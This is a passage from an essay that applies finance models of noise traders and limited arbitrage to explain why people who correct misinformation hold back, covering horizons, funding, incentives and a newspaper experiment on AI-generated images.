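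This is about as clean a test as markets offer. It doesn't prove that noise traders caused the price gaps, but each twin's price tended to move with the stock market of the country where it traded, which suggests that local mood contributed.

De Long and colleagues applied their model to closed-end funds, which are companies that own a portfolio of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Many of these funds sell for less than their portfolio is worth, and the discount varies over time. In the 1973 edition of *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, Burton Malkiel recommended buying them at discounts of 20 to 30%, arguing that the discounts were unlikely to grow. He dropped the recommendation in the 1985 edition, although many funds still sold at a discount, and restored it in the 1989 edition after the discounts had widened. Malkiel was in effect asking for compensation for noise trader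 risk, the risk that noise traders would push the discounts wider still.

### What a corrector has to fear

In public debate, someone who corrects a false claim takes a position by putting her name to a statement, and she loses if the crowd then moves further from her view. Suppose a tenth of her town believes a rumour about a vaccine when she calls it false. If half the town believes it a month later, she may face angry neighbours, a nervous employer and a much smaller audience, although nothing about the vaccine has changed. If she had expected this, she might have worded her post more cautiously or said nothing, which is the equivalent of betting too little.

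*(Mis)information diffusion and the financial market* (Di Francesco and Torren Peraire, 2024) connects the two settings more directly by simulating investors in a social network. Some receive true information about an asset's future dividends, some receive misinformation they believe, and the rest can learn only from their contacts. The misinformed are noise traders in De Long's sense. They never discover their mistake because the asset's payoffs also fluctuate for other reasons, which they can blame when a forecast fails.

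The uninformed investors in that simulation put more trust in contacts whose past forecasts were closer to the payoffs. People in a public debate can do this only when they have a comparable result to check forecasts against. Someone who follows a football tipster gets a result every week, but someone who follows a commentator on immigration may go years without one.

The formula for $\lambda_i$, in which an unpredictable crowd makes informed people commit themselves less, applies to public debate, but the risk discount in the pricing equation does not. The discount exists because somebody has to hold every unit of the risky asset and demands a low price for doing so. In a debate, nobody has to hold an opinion, so informed people can leave a topic to others if it becomes unpleasant to discuss. There is no reason to expect this to push the consensus in one particular direction.

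Real correctors also face fundamental risk, which the basic model leaves out. New evidence may show that the popular claim was partly true. When De Long and colleagues added uncertainty about the dividend to the model, informed traders became even more cautious. In the example with $\mu = 0.3$, noise traders earned 0.05 less than informed ones. If the dividend varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, noise traders earn 0.025 more, and the average price falls from 0.98 to 0.90. Correctors probably face the least risk on claims where the evidence is settled, and the most early in a crisis, when both the crowd's opinion and the facts are changing.

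The informed traders in the model know exactly how mistaken the noise traders are today, which makes their task easier. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) objects that no real trader, however skilled, could fully understand what everyone else is doing. This makes noise trader models less realistic, but it does little to help the case for self-correction. Someone correcting a public debate who doesn't know how many of the accounts she sees are genuine has even more reason to be careful than the model's traders do.

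### A campaign that keeps changing and one that never does

In the model, unpredictability and error are different, and a propagandist could choose between them. Suppose two campaigns about a vaccine can each sway 30% of the audience. One changes its message every week, saying first that the vaccine is deadly, then that it is a miracle the government is hiding, then that it is useless. The other says every week that the vaccine is much more effective than it is.

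In the terms of the model, the changing campaign has an average error of zero and a large variance, say $\rho^* = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The repetitive one has a steady error and hardly any variance, say $\rho^* = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. With $r$ and $\gamma$ as before, the outcomes are very different:

| | Changing themes | One repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Average price (true value 1) | 0.92 | 1.06 |
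| Standard deviation of the price | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| How much each informed trader sells when $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.75 units | 75 units |

The last row shows how much informed traders' holdings differ when the crowd overestimates the price by 0.1, compared with when it makes no error. This difference is a hundred times larger when the error is predictable. Noise trader risk therefore deters correctors far more in the changing campaign than in the predictable one.

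But even when informed traders respond more strongly, the repeated falsehood still keeps the average price 6% too high, because noise traders in the model also see that the price hardly varies and bet just as heavily in the other direction. In reality, traders couldn't each sell 75 units of an asset when only one unit per person exists, and Loewenstein and Willard's objection fully applies here. Noise traders in a real market would lose heavily and run out of credit, but people in a debate don't run out of anything by believing a false claim, so the comparison may fit debate better than markets.

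Repetition also removes a reward that informed traders get. Someone who sells the overpriced asset short at 1.06 earns interest on the extra 0.06, which comes to 0.03 per period, even if the price never falls. A person correcting a repeated falsehood gets no such reward while the belief stays the same. She faces little risk, but she may still decide that opposing it isn't worth the trouble.

Many real campaigns fall between these extremes, with moods that fade slowly. *Noise Traders Incarnate* used individual investors' trades to estimate how noise behaves. It found that the pattern depends heavily on the time scale, and that the usual assumption of independent, normally distributed noise suits monthly data. De Long and colleagues also considered lasting moods. If 90% of today's unusual optimism carries over to the next period, the price isn't expected to move far back toward normal before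 the informed trader has to sell. For the same price error, and with moods that vary as much overall, she bets only about a third as much as she would if each period's mood were independent. A false belief that fades slowly and unpredictably is therefore harder to bet against than one that will be gone by next week.

Whether changing themes increase the risk depends on how the themes relate to one another. If a campaign jumps between a vaccine, a bank and a border dispute, its errors are spread over separate questions. A fact-checking organisation that covers all of them can predict roughly how much work it will have next week, even if it can't predict the subject, much as an arbitrageur can spread money over many small assets. A virologist can't spread her effort this way because she has nothing to add about the bank, so changing themes should deter specialists more than generalists.

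*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that corrections must match the scale and speed at which misinformation spreads. Opponents of the repetitive campaign can write one good correction and use it for months, but opponents of the changing one have to write a new correction every week, and the audience may have moved on before they finish.

A model from finance suggests that correctors might not do better if they knew next week's theme in advance. *Listening to the noise* (Arnold and Russ, 2024) models professional investors who read social media to predict what small investors will buy. When trading happens only once, this information makes prices more accurate because it helps informed traders tell noise from news. When trading continues, they can also use it to buy today what the crowd will want tomorrow, so tomorrow's noise moves today's price. Arnold and Russ found that prices are more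 accurate when the prediction is very poor than when it is very good.

De Long and colleagues noted that traders who must sell soon may do better by anticipating the crowd than by opposing it, although informed traders in their model always push the price toward value. A commentator whose income depends on attention has a similar choice. If she learns on Friday that a rumour will spread on Monday, she can prepare a correction or be the first to publish the rumour.

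## The horizon problem: correctors who cannot afford to wait

Premise 3 is that correctors can hold out until the truth shows. The informed traders described by De Long and colleagues can't, because they have to sell after one period. Their horizon, or how long they can hold a position, is too short to outlast the crowd's mistake. According to De Long and colleagues, noise trader risk is an important deterrent only when the crowd's mistakes last about as long as the arbitrageur's horizon, or longer.

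### What patience can do

Suppose the risky asset sells for 0.88, its average price in the earlier example, and one trader lives forever. She buys one unit and sells short a unit of the safe asset for 1, which leaves her with 0.12. The dividend she receives on the risky asset always covers the dividend she owes on the safe one, so she never has to close the position and can keep the money. De Long and colleagues point out that any such trader could push the price back to 1.

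A longer but finite horizon also helps. A trader who bought the asset cheaply collects a high dividend yield while she waits, which partly offsets the risk in the resale price. She also has more chances to sell, and the crowd needs to value the asset reasonably on only one of them.

To see how much the second reason can matter, suppose an error has a fixed chance of ending each month. The table gives the chance that it ends before a corrector has to stop opposing it.

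| Monthly chance that the error ends | Horizon of 3 months | Horizon of 1 year | Horizon of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

An organisation with enough money for a year will usually outlast the first kind of error and hardly ever the third.

Patience only helps people who know they are right. Adrian (2004), in *Inference, Arbitrage, and Asset Price Volatility*, added arbitrageurs who live forever and don't mind risk to a version of De Long's economy. They remove the effect of noise on the price completely if they know the long-run level of the asset's dividends, but they can make the price more volatile if they have to infer it. A fall in the price might mean that noise traders are gloomy, which is a reason to buy, or that better-informed investors have seen bad news, which is a reason to sell. Adrian's example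 is Enron, whose falling share price in the summer of 2001 could have been a temporary dip but turned out to reflect permanent damage. In a debate, someone with plenty of time but a weak grasp of the evidence may similarly take a claim's growing popularity as a sign that it is true.

### When other people's money sets the horizon

Most professional arbitrageurs invest other people's money, and those people can withdraw it. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, studied what happens when these investors judge arbitrageurs by past returns, an arrangement they called performance-based arbitrage.

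The model has three periods. Arbitrageurs know from the start that the asset is worth $V$, but their backers don't, and noise traders undervalue it. In period 3 the value becomes public and the price rises to $V$. An arbitrageur who buys below $V$ and holds until then is certain to profit, so the only danger is having to sell in period 2.

There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it. Noise traders spend $V - S_1$ in period 1 and $V - S_2$ in period 2, where $S$ measures their pessimism. Arbitrageurs start with funds of $F_1$ and spend $D_1$ of them. If the error continues into period 2, they spend everything they have left, $F_2$. The two prices are

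$$p_1 = V - S_1 + D_1, \qquad p_2 = V - S_2 + F_2,$$

and the funds left in period 2 are

$$F_2 = F_1 - a\,D_1\left(1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}\right).$$

Here $D_1(1 - p_2/p_1)$ is the money that arbitrageurs lose when the price falls. With $a = 1$, nobody replaces that money. With a higher $a$, backers also withdraw part of what remains. At $a = 1.2$, they withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost.

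In Shleifer and Vishny's example, an asset's true value is $V = 1$, arbitrageurs start with funds of $F_1 = 0.2$, and noise traders' pessimism is $S_1 = 0.3$. The sensitivity of arbitrageurs' funds to their past returns is $a = 1.2$. If arbitrageurs invest everything at once, the first price is $1 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$. Noise traders then either recognise the true value, which takes the price to 1, or become more pessimistic, with $S_2 = 0.4$. In the second case, arbitrageurs' funds fall to 0.1636 and the price falls to 0.7636. Arbitrageurs have lost 0.0303 on the asset, and their backers have withdrawn another 0.0061.

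At that price, the asset is certain to return 31% by period 3, while someone who bought at 0.9 and managed to hold on would earn 11%. Arbitrageurs would like to buy much more of it, but they have to sell just when the pricing error is largest, and their holdings fall from 0.222 units to 0.214.

The retreat in this example is small, and most of the damage comes from losses that nobody replaces. Other values of $a$ make this clear, assuming that arbitrageurs still invest everything in period 1:

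| How backers respond to losses | Funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Units held (0.222 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace all losses ($a = 0$) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| They neither add nor withdraw money ($a = 1$) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| They withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost ($a = 1.2$) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| They withdraw a dollar per dollar lost ($a = 2$) | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |
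| They withdraw two dollars per dollar lost ($a = 3$) | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

Arbitrageurs who foresee this hold back some money in period 1 if the chance of a deeper error is above about 35%, so the price starts out lower. With a 50% chance, they invest 0.174 of their 0.2 and the first price is 0.874.

The backers can't follow the arbitrageur's strategy, so they can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck, a crowd that has become more mistaken, or a bad arbitrageur. If they knew that everyone they might hire was equally able, a loss would be a reason to invest more. Because they don't know this, it is sensible for them to withdraw money after poor results, even though that is when the expected return is highest.

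Shleifer and Vishny give the real example of American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As the shares fell, many investors who specialised in cheap stocks bought heavily. When they kept falling, many of these investors lost most of the money they managed, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

Shleifer and Vishny also list several things that could weaken the effect. Backers often react late, so an arbitrageur may get through a moderate fall. Some funds don't let investors withdraw for one to three years. A fund with several unrelated positions will rarely lose on all of them at once. Older funds with a good reputation probably keep their backers for longer, and arbitrageurs with independent money can buy when the others have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny still expect these protections to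 fail after a very large shock, because most of the specialists will have committed their money by then, and outsiders don't know the market well enough to replace them.

Judging arbitrageurs by performance can even speed up a correction. If the price recovers gradually, their early gains attract new money, which they use to push the recovery further. Shleifer and Vishny therefore drew no general conclusion about whether a higher $a$ makes markets less accurate. They were more confident in their claim about extreme errors, when people most need correctors.

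### Waiting for the others to move

Correctors may hold back even when they have enough money. In April 1999 the stock market valued Priceline, a website that sold airline tickets, at $30 billion, more than all the major US airlines combined. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, used this example to ask why professional traders who agree that a price is wrong often don't trade on it. In their model, arbitrageurs have enough money between them to correct the price, but none has enough alone, so the price corrects only once a certain share of them have traded. Each has to guess when the others will act, and Abreu and Brunnermeier called the danger of guessing wrong synchronization risk.

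Waiting is tempting because holding a position costs money. A short seller, for example, pays to borrow the shares and has to set cash aside. An arbitrageur in the model therefore trades only when

$$h \times b = c,$$

where $b$ is the size of the error, $c$ is the cost of holding the position per month and $h$ is the chance, as she sees it, that the correction will come in the next month (all but $h$ as a share of the price). If a share is overpriced by 20% and the position costs 1% a month, she waits until she thinks this chance has reached 5%. The others are making the same calculation, and the longer they wait, the lower $h$ is for her. They do all trade eventually, since anyone who waits too long misses the profit. Large errors last less long than small ones because they are worth acting on even when $h$ is low.

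The waiting continues even after all arbitrageurs know about the error, because they learn of it at different times. Suppose the news takes 30 days to reach them all. The last to hear it thinks she may have been the first. After another 30 days she can be sure that everyone knows, but not that everyone else is sure of it too. However much time passes, some doubt of this kind remains about when the others will act.

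Correctors have a further reason to wait if the error is also growing. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), arbitrageurs who know that a bubble will burst stay invested because they earn more while it grows, and each hopes to get out just before the end. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that internet stocks were overvalued but held them into the crash of 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth", he said. The manager of another fund, Tiger, had refused to buy them at all, and it closed because it couldn't match the returns of those who did.

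These models depend on the strong assumption that the price doesn't react to informed selling until enough people have sold. Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, lists this assumption among the standard criticisms of bubble models, along with their reliance on irrational traders, and responds with a version in which every trader is rational. In public debate the assumption is only partly true. A single good correction can persuade some readers immediately, but a newspaper or a ministry may well ignore one dissenting scientist and reconsider when it hears from ten.

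When correction takes a critical mass, correctors can agree on a date. Suppose twenty nutrition scientists privately doubt a popular claim about a diet, and each would speak up if nine others did. An open letter lets them speak together, so nobody has to go first. A public event can do the same without any planning. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2003 model, news can have an effect out of proportion to its content because it lets everyone act at the same time. The retraction of a well-known study might work this way.

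Announcing that a price is wrong may not be enough to correct it. Abreu and Brunnermeier doubted that such announcements would be credible, because anyone with a position gains by moving the price, whether or not they know anything. Machine-generated noise makes this problem worse in public debate, because an operator with a thousand fake accounts can imitate a group of dissenting experts. Real experts therefore need signatures that readers can check.

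### Publicity as a way to shorten the wait

An arbitrageur who can't wait for the truth to come out may be able to reveal it sooner by publishing evidence. In July 2014 a small firm called Gotham City Research published evidence of accounting fraud at the Spanish company Gowex. The share price collapsed and Gowex filed for bankruptcy. Pagano and Kovbasyuk (2020), in *Advertising Arbitrage*, give this as an example of investors who take a position and then publish their reasons. They also cite a study of 31 such investors, who bet against 124 US companies between 2006 and 2011 and published reports on them. The investors earned substantial excess returns, especially when the reports contained hard evidence.

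In Pagano and Kovbasyuk's model, an arbitrageur learns something about an asset's final value but has to sell before that value becomes public. Without publicity, the information is worthless to him, because nothing moves the price toward the value while he holds the asset. If he advertises it and investors read it, they trade on it and the price moves before he has to sell. He also does better when there is less noise trading, since noise makes his selling price less predictable, whereas Black's informed traders needed noise to profit.

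Publicity has a limit, because each investor can take in only $K$ messages. If arbitrageurs advertise $L$ assets and $L$ is larger than $K$, each investor reads a random selection, and only a share $K/L$ of them learn about any one asset. The profit on each asset depends on the square of that share. When more investors read the message, the price moves further, and since the outcome is also less risky, the arbitrageur takes a bigger position. With more than $K$ messages, the total gain is proportional to

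$$L \times \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{K^2}{L}.$$

If investors can read only four messages, sending four produces a gain of 4, but sending eight produces a gain of only 2. A single arbitrageur who knew about eight errors would therefore advertise only four of them.

Several arbitrageurs who each know about different errors don't show this restraint. Suppose five of them each have four errors to report. If they all report everything, investors face 20 messages, the total gain is 0.8 and each arbitrageur gets 0.16. One who sent only a single message would get about 0.06, since most of the benefit would go to the other four. So they all keep publishing, investors remain overloaded and the errors persist.

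Arbitrageurs who know about the same errors may all publicise a minor one while a much larger one goes unnoticed, because anyone who brings up the larger one draws attention away from the positions they already share. In the model, this can happen even when the neglected error would be worth twice as much to them. Pagano and Kovbasyuk suggest that this may explain why markets paid so little attention to mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

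Every message in this model contains real information, but noise would also use up readers' attention if they couldn't tell it from corrections in advance. If each reader picks four messages at random, adding 16 worthless messages to four good corrections cuts the share of readers who see any given correction from 100% to 20%. Using AI to write more corrections would make this worse if they covered minor errors. Real readers don't choose at random, and someone who reads only a few trusted outlets avoids much of the problem. But the model is still a good reason for correctors to agree on a few important errors to correct, instead of answering everything.

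### Questions with a date and questions without one

A corrector has to wait for the resolution, the event that publicly settles a question. Shleifer and Vishny observed that professional arbitrage was concentrated in bond and currency markets, where traders can work out what something is worth and collect their profit fairly soon. It was less common in shares, where the evidence arrives slowly. A portfolio of cheap "value" stocks had only about a 60% chance of beating the American market over one year, but a much better chance over five. A manager whose clients review the results every year may avoid such a strategy, even if it is good.

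De Long and colleagues report that a closed-end fund's discount becomes much smaller when the fund announces that it will convert to an ordinary fund, whose investors can redeem their shares for what the portfolio is worth. The portfolio hasn't changed, but traders now have a date when they can redeem at that value, so they no longer have to worry about what the crowd will think of the fund in ten years' time.

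A false claim about who won an election or whether a hurricane will hit a city is settled within days or weeks, so a corrector can tell her employer or donors in advance when to judge her. She can't do this for claims about the effects of a new drug over 20 years, and people may also be more likely to get such claims wrong. De Long and colleagues thought noise traders were more likely to be confused about uncertain payments in the distant future than about immediate, certain ones. So it may be hardest to keep correctors working on the questions where patience is most needed.

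Some questions, such as whether a war would have happened under a different president, are never resolved, so in Shleifer and Vishny's terms, period 3 never comes. A corrector may be right and never be able to prove it, so her backers have to judge her by something else, such as the size of her audience. She can sometimes get around this by finding a narrower question that will be resolved by a known date. Nobody will settle whether immigration is good for a country, but someone who says that it is causing a crime wave has implied something about next year's crime figures, and a corrector can point out that implication before the figures appear.

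The comparison with arbitrage is weaker for a single correction. An arbitrageur has to keep money in a position until the price moves, but someone who posts a correction can leave it online and do something else. Her horizon matters when she has to keep responding because the claim returns, people attack her, or the correction's effect fades. It matters most for organisations that correct errors every day and have to pay their staff.

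### Why fact-checkers lost a major backer

Fact-checkers, like arbitrage funds, depend on other people's money. In December 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying independent fact-checkers to review posts, after critics accused Facebook of spreading false stories during the US presidential election. The programme became one of the main sources of income for fact-checkers around the world, according to annual surveys by the International Fact-Checking Network, which represents them. In January 2025, Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead.

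In Shleifer and Vishny's model, backers leave because the error has grown and the arbitrageur has lost money, which doesn't describe either of Meta's decisions very well. Meta began paying in 2016 because people thought the problem was getting worse. A fund's investors want a return, but a company under pressure or a charitable donor may pay more when there seem to be more errors to correct. This should make premise 3 easier to satisfy in public debate than in finance, as long as the backers keep caring about the problem.

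Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, justified leaving by criticizing the fact-checkers' performance. He said they had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Losing the public's trust would be a failure for a corrector. But the announcement included no figure for how often the fact-checkers' verdicts had been wrong, and Meta itself had decided what to do with the posts they flagged.

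Politics is a more convincing explanation. The announcement came two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg and whose supporters had long called the programme censorship. Zuckerberg described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he answered "probably". Cost is the least convincing explanation. Meta said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016, less than 0.1% of its revenue in 2024 alone. These motives can overlap, since a company that sees little benefit in a programme will give it up more easily under political pressure.

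Whatever the motive, the fact-checkers lost income for reasons that had little to do with the accuracy of their corrections. They were also unusually vulnerable because so many of them relied on the same company. The arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model have many backers with different opinions, so after a bad year they lose some of their funding but rarely all of it, whereas a fact-checker with one large client can lose most of its budget in a day. The US government's freeze on foreign aid, also in January 2025, interrupted grants to some fact-checkers abroad.

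### Correctors with independent means

Shleifer and Vishny thought that arbitrageurs whose funding doesn't depend on recent results could undo much of the harm done by forced sales. Public debate has similar correctors. A professor with tenure can oppose a popular error for decades without losing her salary. Unpaid volunteers write Wikipedia, and the foundation that runs it is funded mostly by small donations from a great many readers, so no single donor can put much pressure on it to produce quick results. The volunteers can still lose interest, but their articles remain, and others can keep defending them.

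Public broadcasters have a longer horizon than most fact-checkers, though a less secure one than Wikipedia's. The BBC gets most of its income from a licence fee that British households pay whether or not they like its programmes, so it can keep specialist reporters on a subject through years when few people are interested in it. But politicians set the fee, and a hostile government can cut a broadcaster's public funding. In the United States, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion of funding for public broadcasting in July 2025, and the corporation that distributed the money began to shut down within weeks.

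Correctors with independent means still face the synchronization problem. Wikipedia's rules require its editors to rely on published sources and forbid them to add their own research. An editor who knows the newspapers are wrong has to wait until a reliable source reports the error. Wikipedia can keep a correction in front of readers for many years, but a scientist, journalist or fact-checker has to publish it first.

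## What an accurate speaker gains from correcting an error

Suppose a rumour that a company has lost its biggest customer pushes its share price from $100 to $80. An analyst sees from public shipping records that the rumour is false and buys 1,000 shares at $80. When the company publishes its results, the price returns to $100, and she has made $20,000 at the expense of the people who sold to her.

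Suppose a false rumour spreads that a common blood-pressure drug causes cancer, and 2,000 people in a town are thinking of giving it up. A pharmacist who knows the truth can't profit by buying something from the people who believe the rumour. He can only spend his weekend writing a careful explanation. If the explanation is worth $50 to each of the 2,000, the town gains $100,000, but the pharmacist receives no money, only some thanks and some angry messages.

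Premise 4 is that people who correct errors earn more from being right than the correction costs them. If a correction costs $c$ and is worth $b$ to each of $N$ people, it is worth making when $Nb > c$. But the pharmacist has a financial reason to make it only if his own gain $g$ is larger than $c$. A bigger audience raises $Nb$ but may leave $g$ at zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that an error can persist even when some people know better, if none of them can profit from betting against it. For example, someone who notices that a house is too cheap can buy it, but someone who thinks houses are too expensive has no practical way to sell one short, so overpricing can last. Another of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed had been too tight for years. Economists who saw the mistake couldn't earn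 anything by fixing it, and the officials who could fix it had little to gain personally. Most public claims also have no market where people can bet on them, though some do. But people correct plenty of errors for reasons other than profit.

### Why informed traders need some noise

Even the analyst profits only because the price is wrong when she buys. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), turned this into a paradox. Suppose information costs money and prices reveal everything informed traders know. Each informed trader could then stop paying for information, read it off the price and do just as well. But if they all stop, the price reveals nothing, and buying information becomes profitable again. Neither outcome is stable, so prices can't be fully accurate if information costs money.

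In their model, traders can discover part of an asset's return by paying $c$, and nobody can know the rest. The supply of the asset also varies at random. A trader who sees only a low price can't tell whether informed traders have bad news or there is simply more of the asset to sell. Traders keep paying for information until it is no better than watching the price for free. At that point, someone who sees only the price faces $e^{2ac}$ times as much uncertainty (measured as variance) as someone who paid, where $a$ is the traders' aversion to risk. It follows that

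$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}.$$

Here $\rho^2$ is the share of the discoverable information that the price reveals, and $n$ is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest. With $n = 1$ and $ac = 0.05$, the price reveals about 89% of the information. If the information costs twice as much, the share falls to 78%.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise hides more of what informed traders know, which makes the information more valuable, so more traders pay for it. If the random variation in supply doubles, the share of informed traders doubles too, and the price reveals exactly as much as before. This offset stops once everyone is informed. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove their result only for one kind of risk aversion and normally distributed returns, so the offset may not be exact in other cases. Black thought that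 extra noise left prices less accurate, but all three thought that it raises the reward for being informed.

The pharmacist has no such protection. If the number of false rumours doubles, he has twice as many to answer and earns nothing extra. He also gives his information away when he corrects an error, whereas the analyst buys her shares before the price reveals what she knows. A reward in public debate would work like trading profit only if it depended on being right and grew as errors became more common.

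### Reputation and duty

A speaker can earn a good reputation by being accurate. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik left her job at a biotech company in 2019 to search scientific papers for duplicated and manipulated images. Journals have since retracted more than a thousand papers that she flagged. She has made a career of this work, winning major prizes and living partly on donations and consulting. She has also been harassed, and a French researcher whose work she criticized filed a legal complaint against her.

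Bik's work has two advantages that most corrections lack. Anyone can see that two images are the same, and a retraction publicly confirms that she was right. The pharmacist might wait years for such proof, and by then few readers would remember who had corrected the rumour. Reputation also depends on being noticed. A trader can profit without anyone knowing his name, but the fiftieth pharmacist to refute the rumour probably gains no reputation, even if he is the only one his own customers read.

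Professional duty can motivate experts to correct an error even if the audience doesn't recognize who was right. In his 2006 Cato Unbound essay, "The Myth of the Rational Voter", Bryan Caplan ended his list of remedies for voters' errors by urging experts to be less modest and to spend their time in public on the questions where they disagree with the public.

Many doctors and scientists correct errors without any reward, and the pharmacist may well write his explanation because he thinks a pharmacist should. But a sense of duty doesn't give them more time. When the number of rumours doubles, trading profit would attract new people to the work, while relying on duty mostly means more work for those already doing it.

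### Whether votes reward the truth

Politicians have a strong reason to point out each other's mistakes. Donald Wittman, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, partly based his defence of democracy on this idea in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). According to a review in Mises Daily, he argued that politicians, like businesspeople, can gain by providing information and clearing up confusion. Voters don't have to study every question themselves if a rival is keen to tell them when the government is wrong.

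Caplan replied that voters have little use for such help because false political beliefs cost them almost nothing. Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin his life. But suppose a voter's mistaken view of trade would cost her $1,000 if it became policy, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost of her mistake is then a hundredth of a cent, so even a slight emotional attachment to the belief makes it worth keeping.

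A politician who corrects a popular error may therefore lose votes. In the 1996 survey that Caplan used, 47% of the public thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists thought it was no reason at all. Caplan expected voters to reward politicians who held the public's view or pretended to.

Wittman (2005), in *Reply to Caplan*, agreed that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when the consequences for them are small. He denied that Caplan had shown voters to be less rational than consumers, who suffer from their own mistakes and still spend at least tens of millions of dollars on worthless remedies. This is a fair point. The pharmacist's readers have their own health at stake, but they still may not want to hear the truth.

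Wittman also argued that it can be rational to remain misinformed. In a poll from October 2004, 52% of George W. Bush's supporters believed that Saddam Hussein had helped the September 11 hijackers, compared with 23% of John Kerry's supporters. Wittman reasoned that strong Bush supporters would have voted for him anyway, so they had no reason to check. That may excuse the voters, but it undermines the idea that rivals gain by exposing errors. If the truth wouldn't have changed these people's votes, Kerry had little to gain by telling them.

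In *Rejoinder to Wittman*, Caplan wrote that Wittman had virtually abandoned the assumption that voters' beliefs are right on average, and that Wittman's weaker standard of rationality was compatible with "vast democratic inefficiency". Caplan later interviewed him for a podcast and reported, in *Wittman Versus the Last 25 Years of American Democracy*, that Wittman had become deeply disillusioned with American democracy.

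One man's change of mind doesn't settle the question, and fiercer competition might not either. *Accountability and Political Competition* (Camargo and Degan, 2019) models politicians who want to stay in office and finds that making it easier to challenge them can either strengthen or weaken their incentive to act in voters' interests.

Voters seem to reward some corrections and not others. A politician gains by exposing a rival minister's false expense claims, because undecided voters dislike fraud and the minister's party can't easily defend it. He gains much less by correcting an error that his own supporters share or that voters like to believe. A false accusation can also win votes if people believe it.

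### Audiences that pay for justifications

In a market, the analyst earns money by trading against people who are wrong, but a political writer may earn more by agreeing with them. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, Williams (2022) observes that people often want to hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as pride or party loyalty. But they can't simply decide to believe it. They need justifications that seem good enough to defend it in an argument. When many people want to hold the same belief, others can earn money, attention and status by supplying those justifications.

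Such justifications can be true. A newspaper can serve a partisan audience with only accurate stories by choosing which ones to run. Williams cites research showing that American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more coverage to scandals involving Republicans, and that newspapers with mostly Republican readers did the reverse. Someone who read both kinds would learn about most of the scandals. So this market pays people to expose errors, but mainly the other side's, and its customers mostly never believed those errors.

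Williams calls his article speculative, and part of the evidence has a more charitable explanation. People can reasonably trust a source more if it has agreed with them on things they think they know, so they may choose partisan news because they want the truth. Williams answers that partisans will pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which is hard to explain if they only want the truth. He also cites an experiment in which people accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party but supported the party as much as before. He takes this as a sign that the claim had justified their loyalty rather than caused it. But Wittman's voters, who would have chosen the same candidate anyway, would behave the same way.

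Justifications lose their value once the audience recognizes them as false, so people who sell them have a reason to discredit anyone who might point this out. The American radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit". Anyone who tries to correct a belief that these justifications support competes with people who earn a living by defending it. Language models could lower those earnings by making justifications easier to write, but this would hardly reduce the audience's demand for them.

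### A newspaper that made its readers doubt pictures

Some people pay for accuracy, and noise may make them willing to pay more. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and some website visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz. About 17,200 people took it, 94% of them already subscribers.

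The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of two quizzes. In the first, readers saw three pairs of news pictures and had to say which picture in each pair an AI had generated (the left, the right, both or neither). In the second, they saw three pairs of real pictures and had to say in which countries they were taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 88% in the geography quiz.

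In July 2026, Campante, Durante and colleagues reported fuller results in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. For about 6,000 of the quiz-takers, the researchers could also follow what each person did on the newspaper's website and whether that person kept subscribing.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz, compared with the geography quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | up 0.3 standard deviations |
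| Trust in news sources, combined | down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Trust in the *Süddeutsche* | down 0.06 standard deviations |
| Amount readers said they would pay for news | no detectable change |
| Daily visits in the first three days | up 2.5% |
| Share still subscribing after five months | up 1.2 percentage points |

The AI quiz made readers trust the newspaper slightly less and use it slightly more. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less accurate, but does less damage to sources that can filter out fakes. Suppose the variance of the error is 1 for a good newspaper and 2 for a social media feed. If AI adds 0.5 to the newspaper's variance and 2 to the feed's, they become 1.5 and 4. The newspaper is less accurate, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 1 to 2.5. If it couldn't filter out any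 fakes, its variance would also rise by 2, and its advantage would stay at 1.

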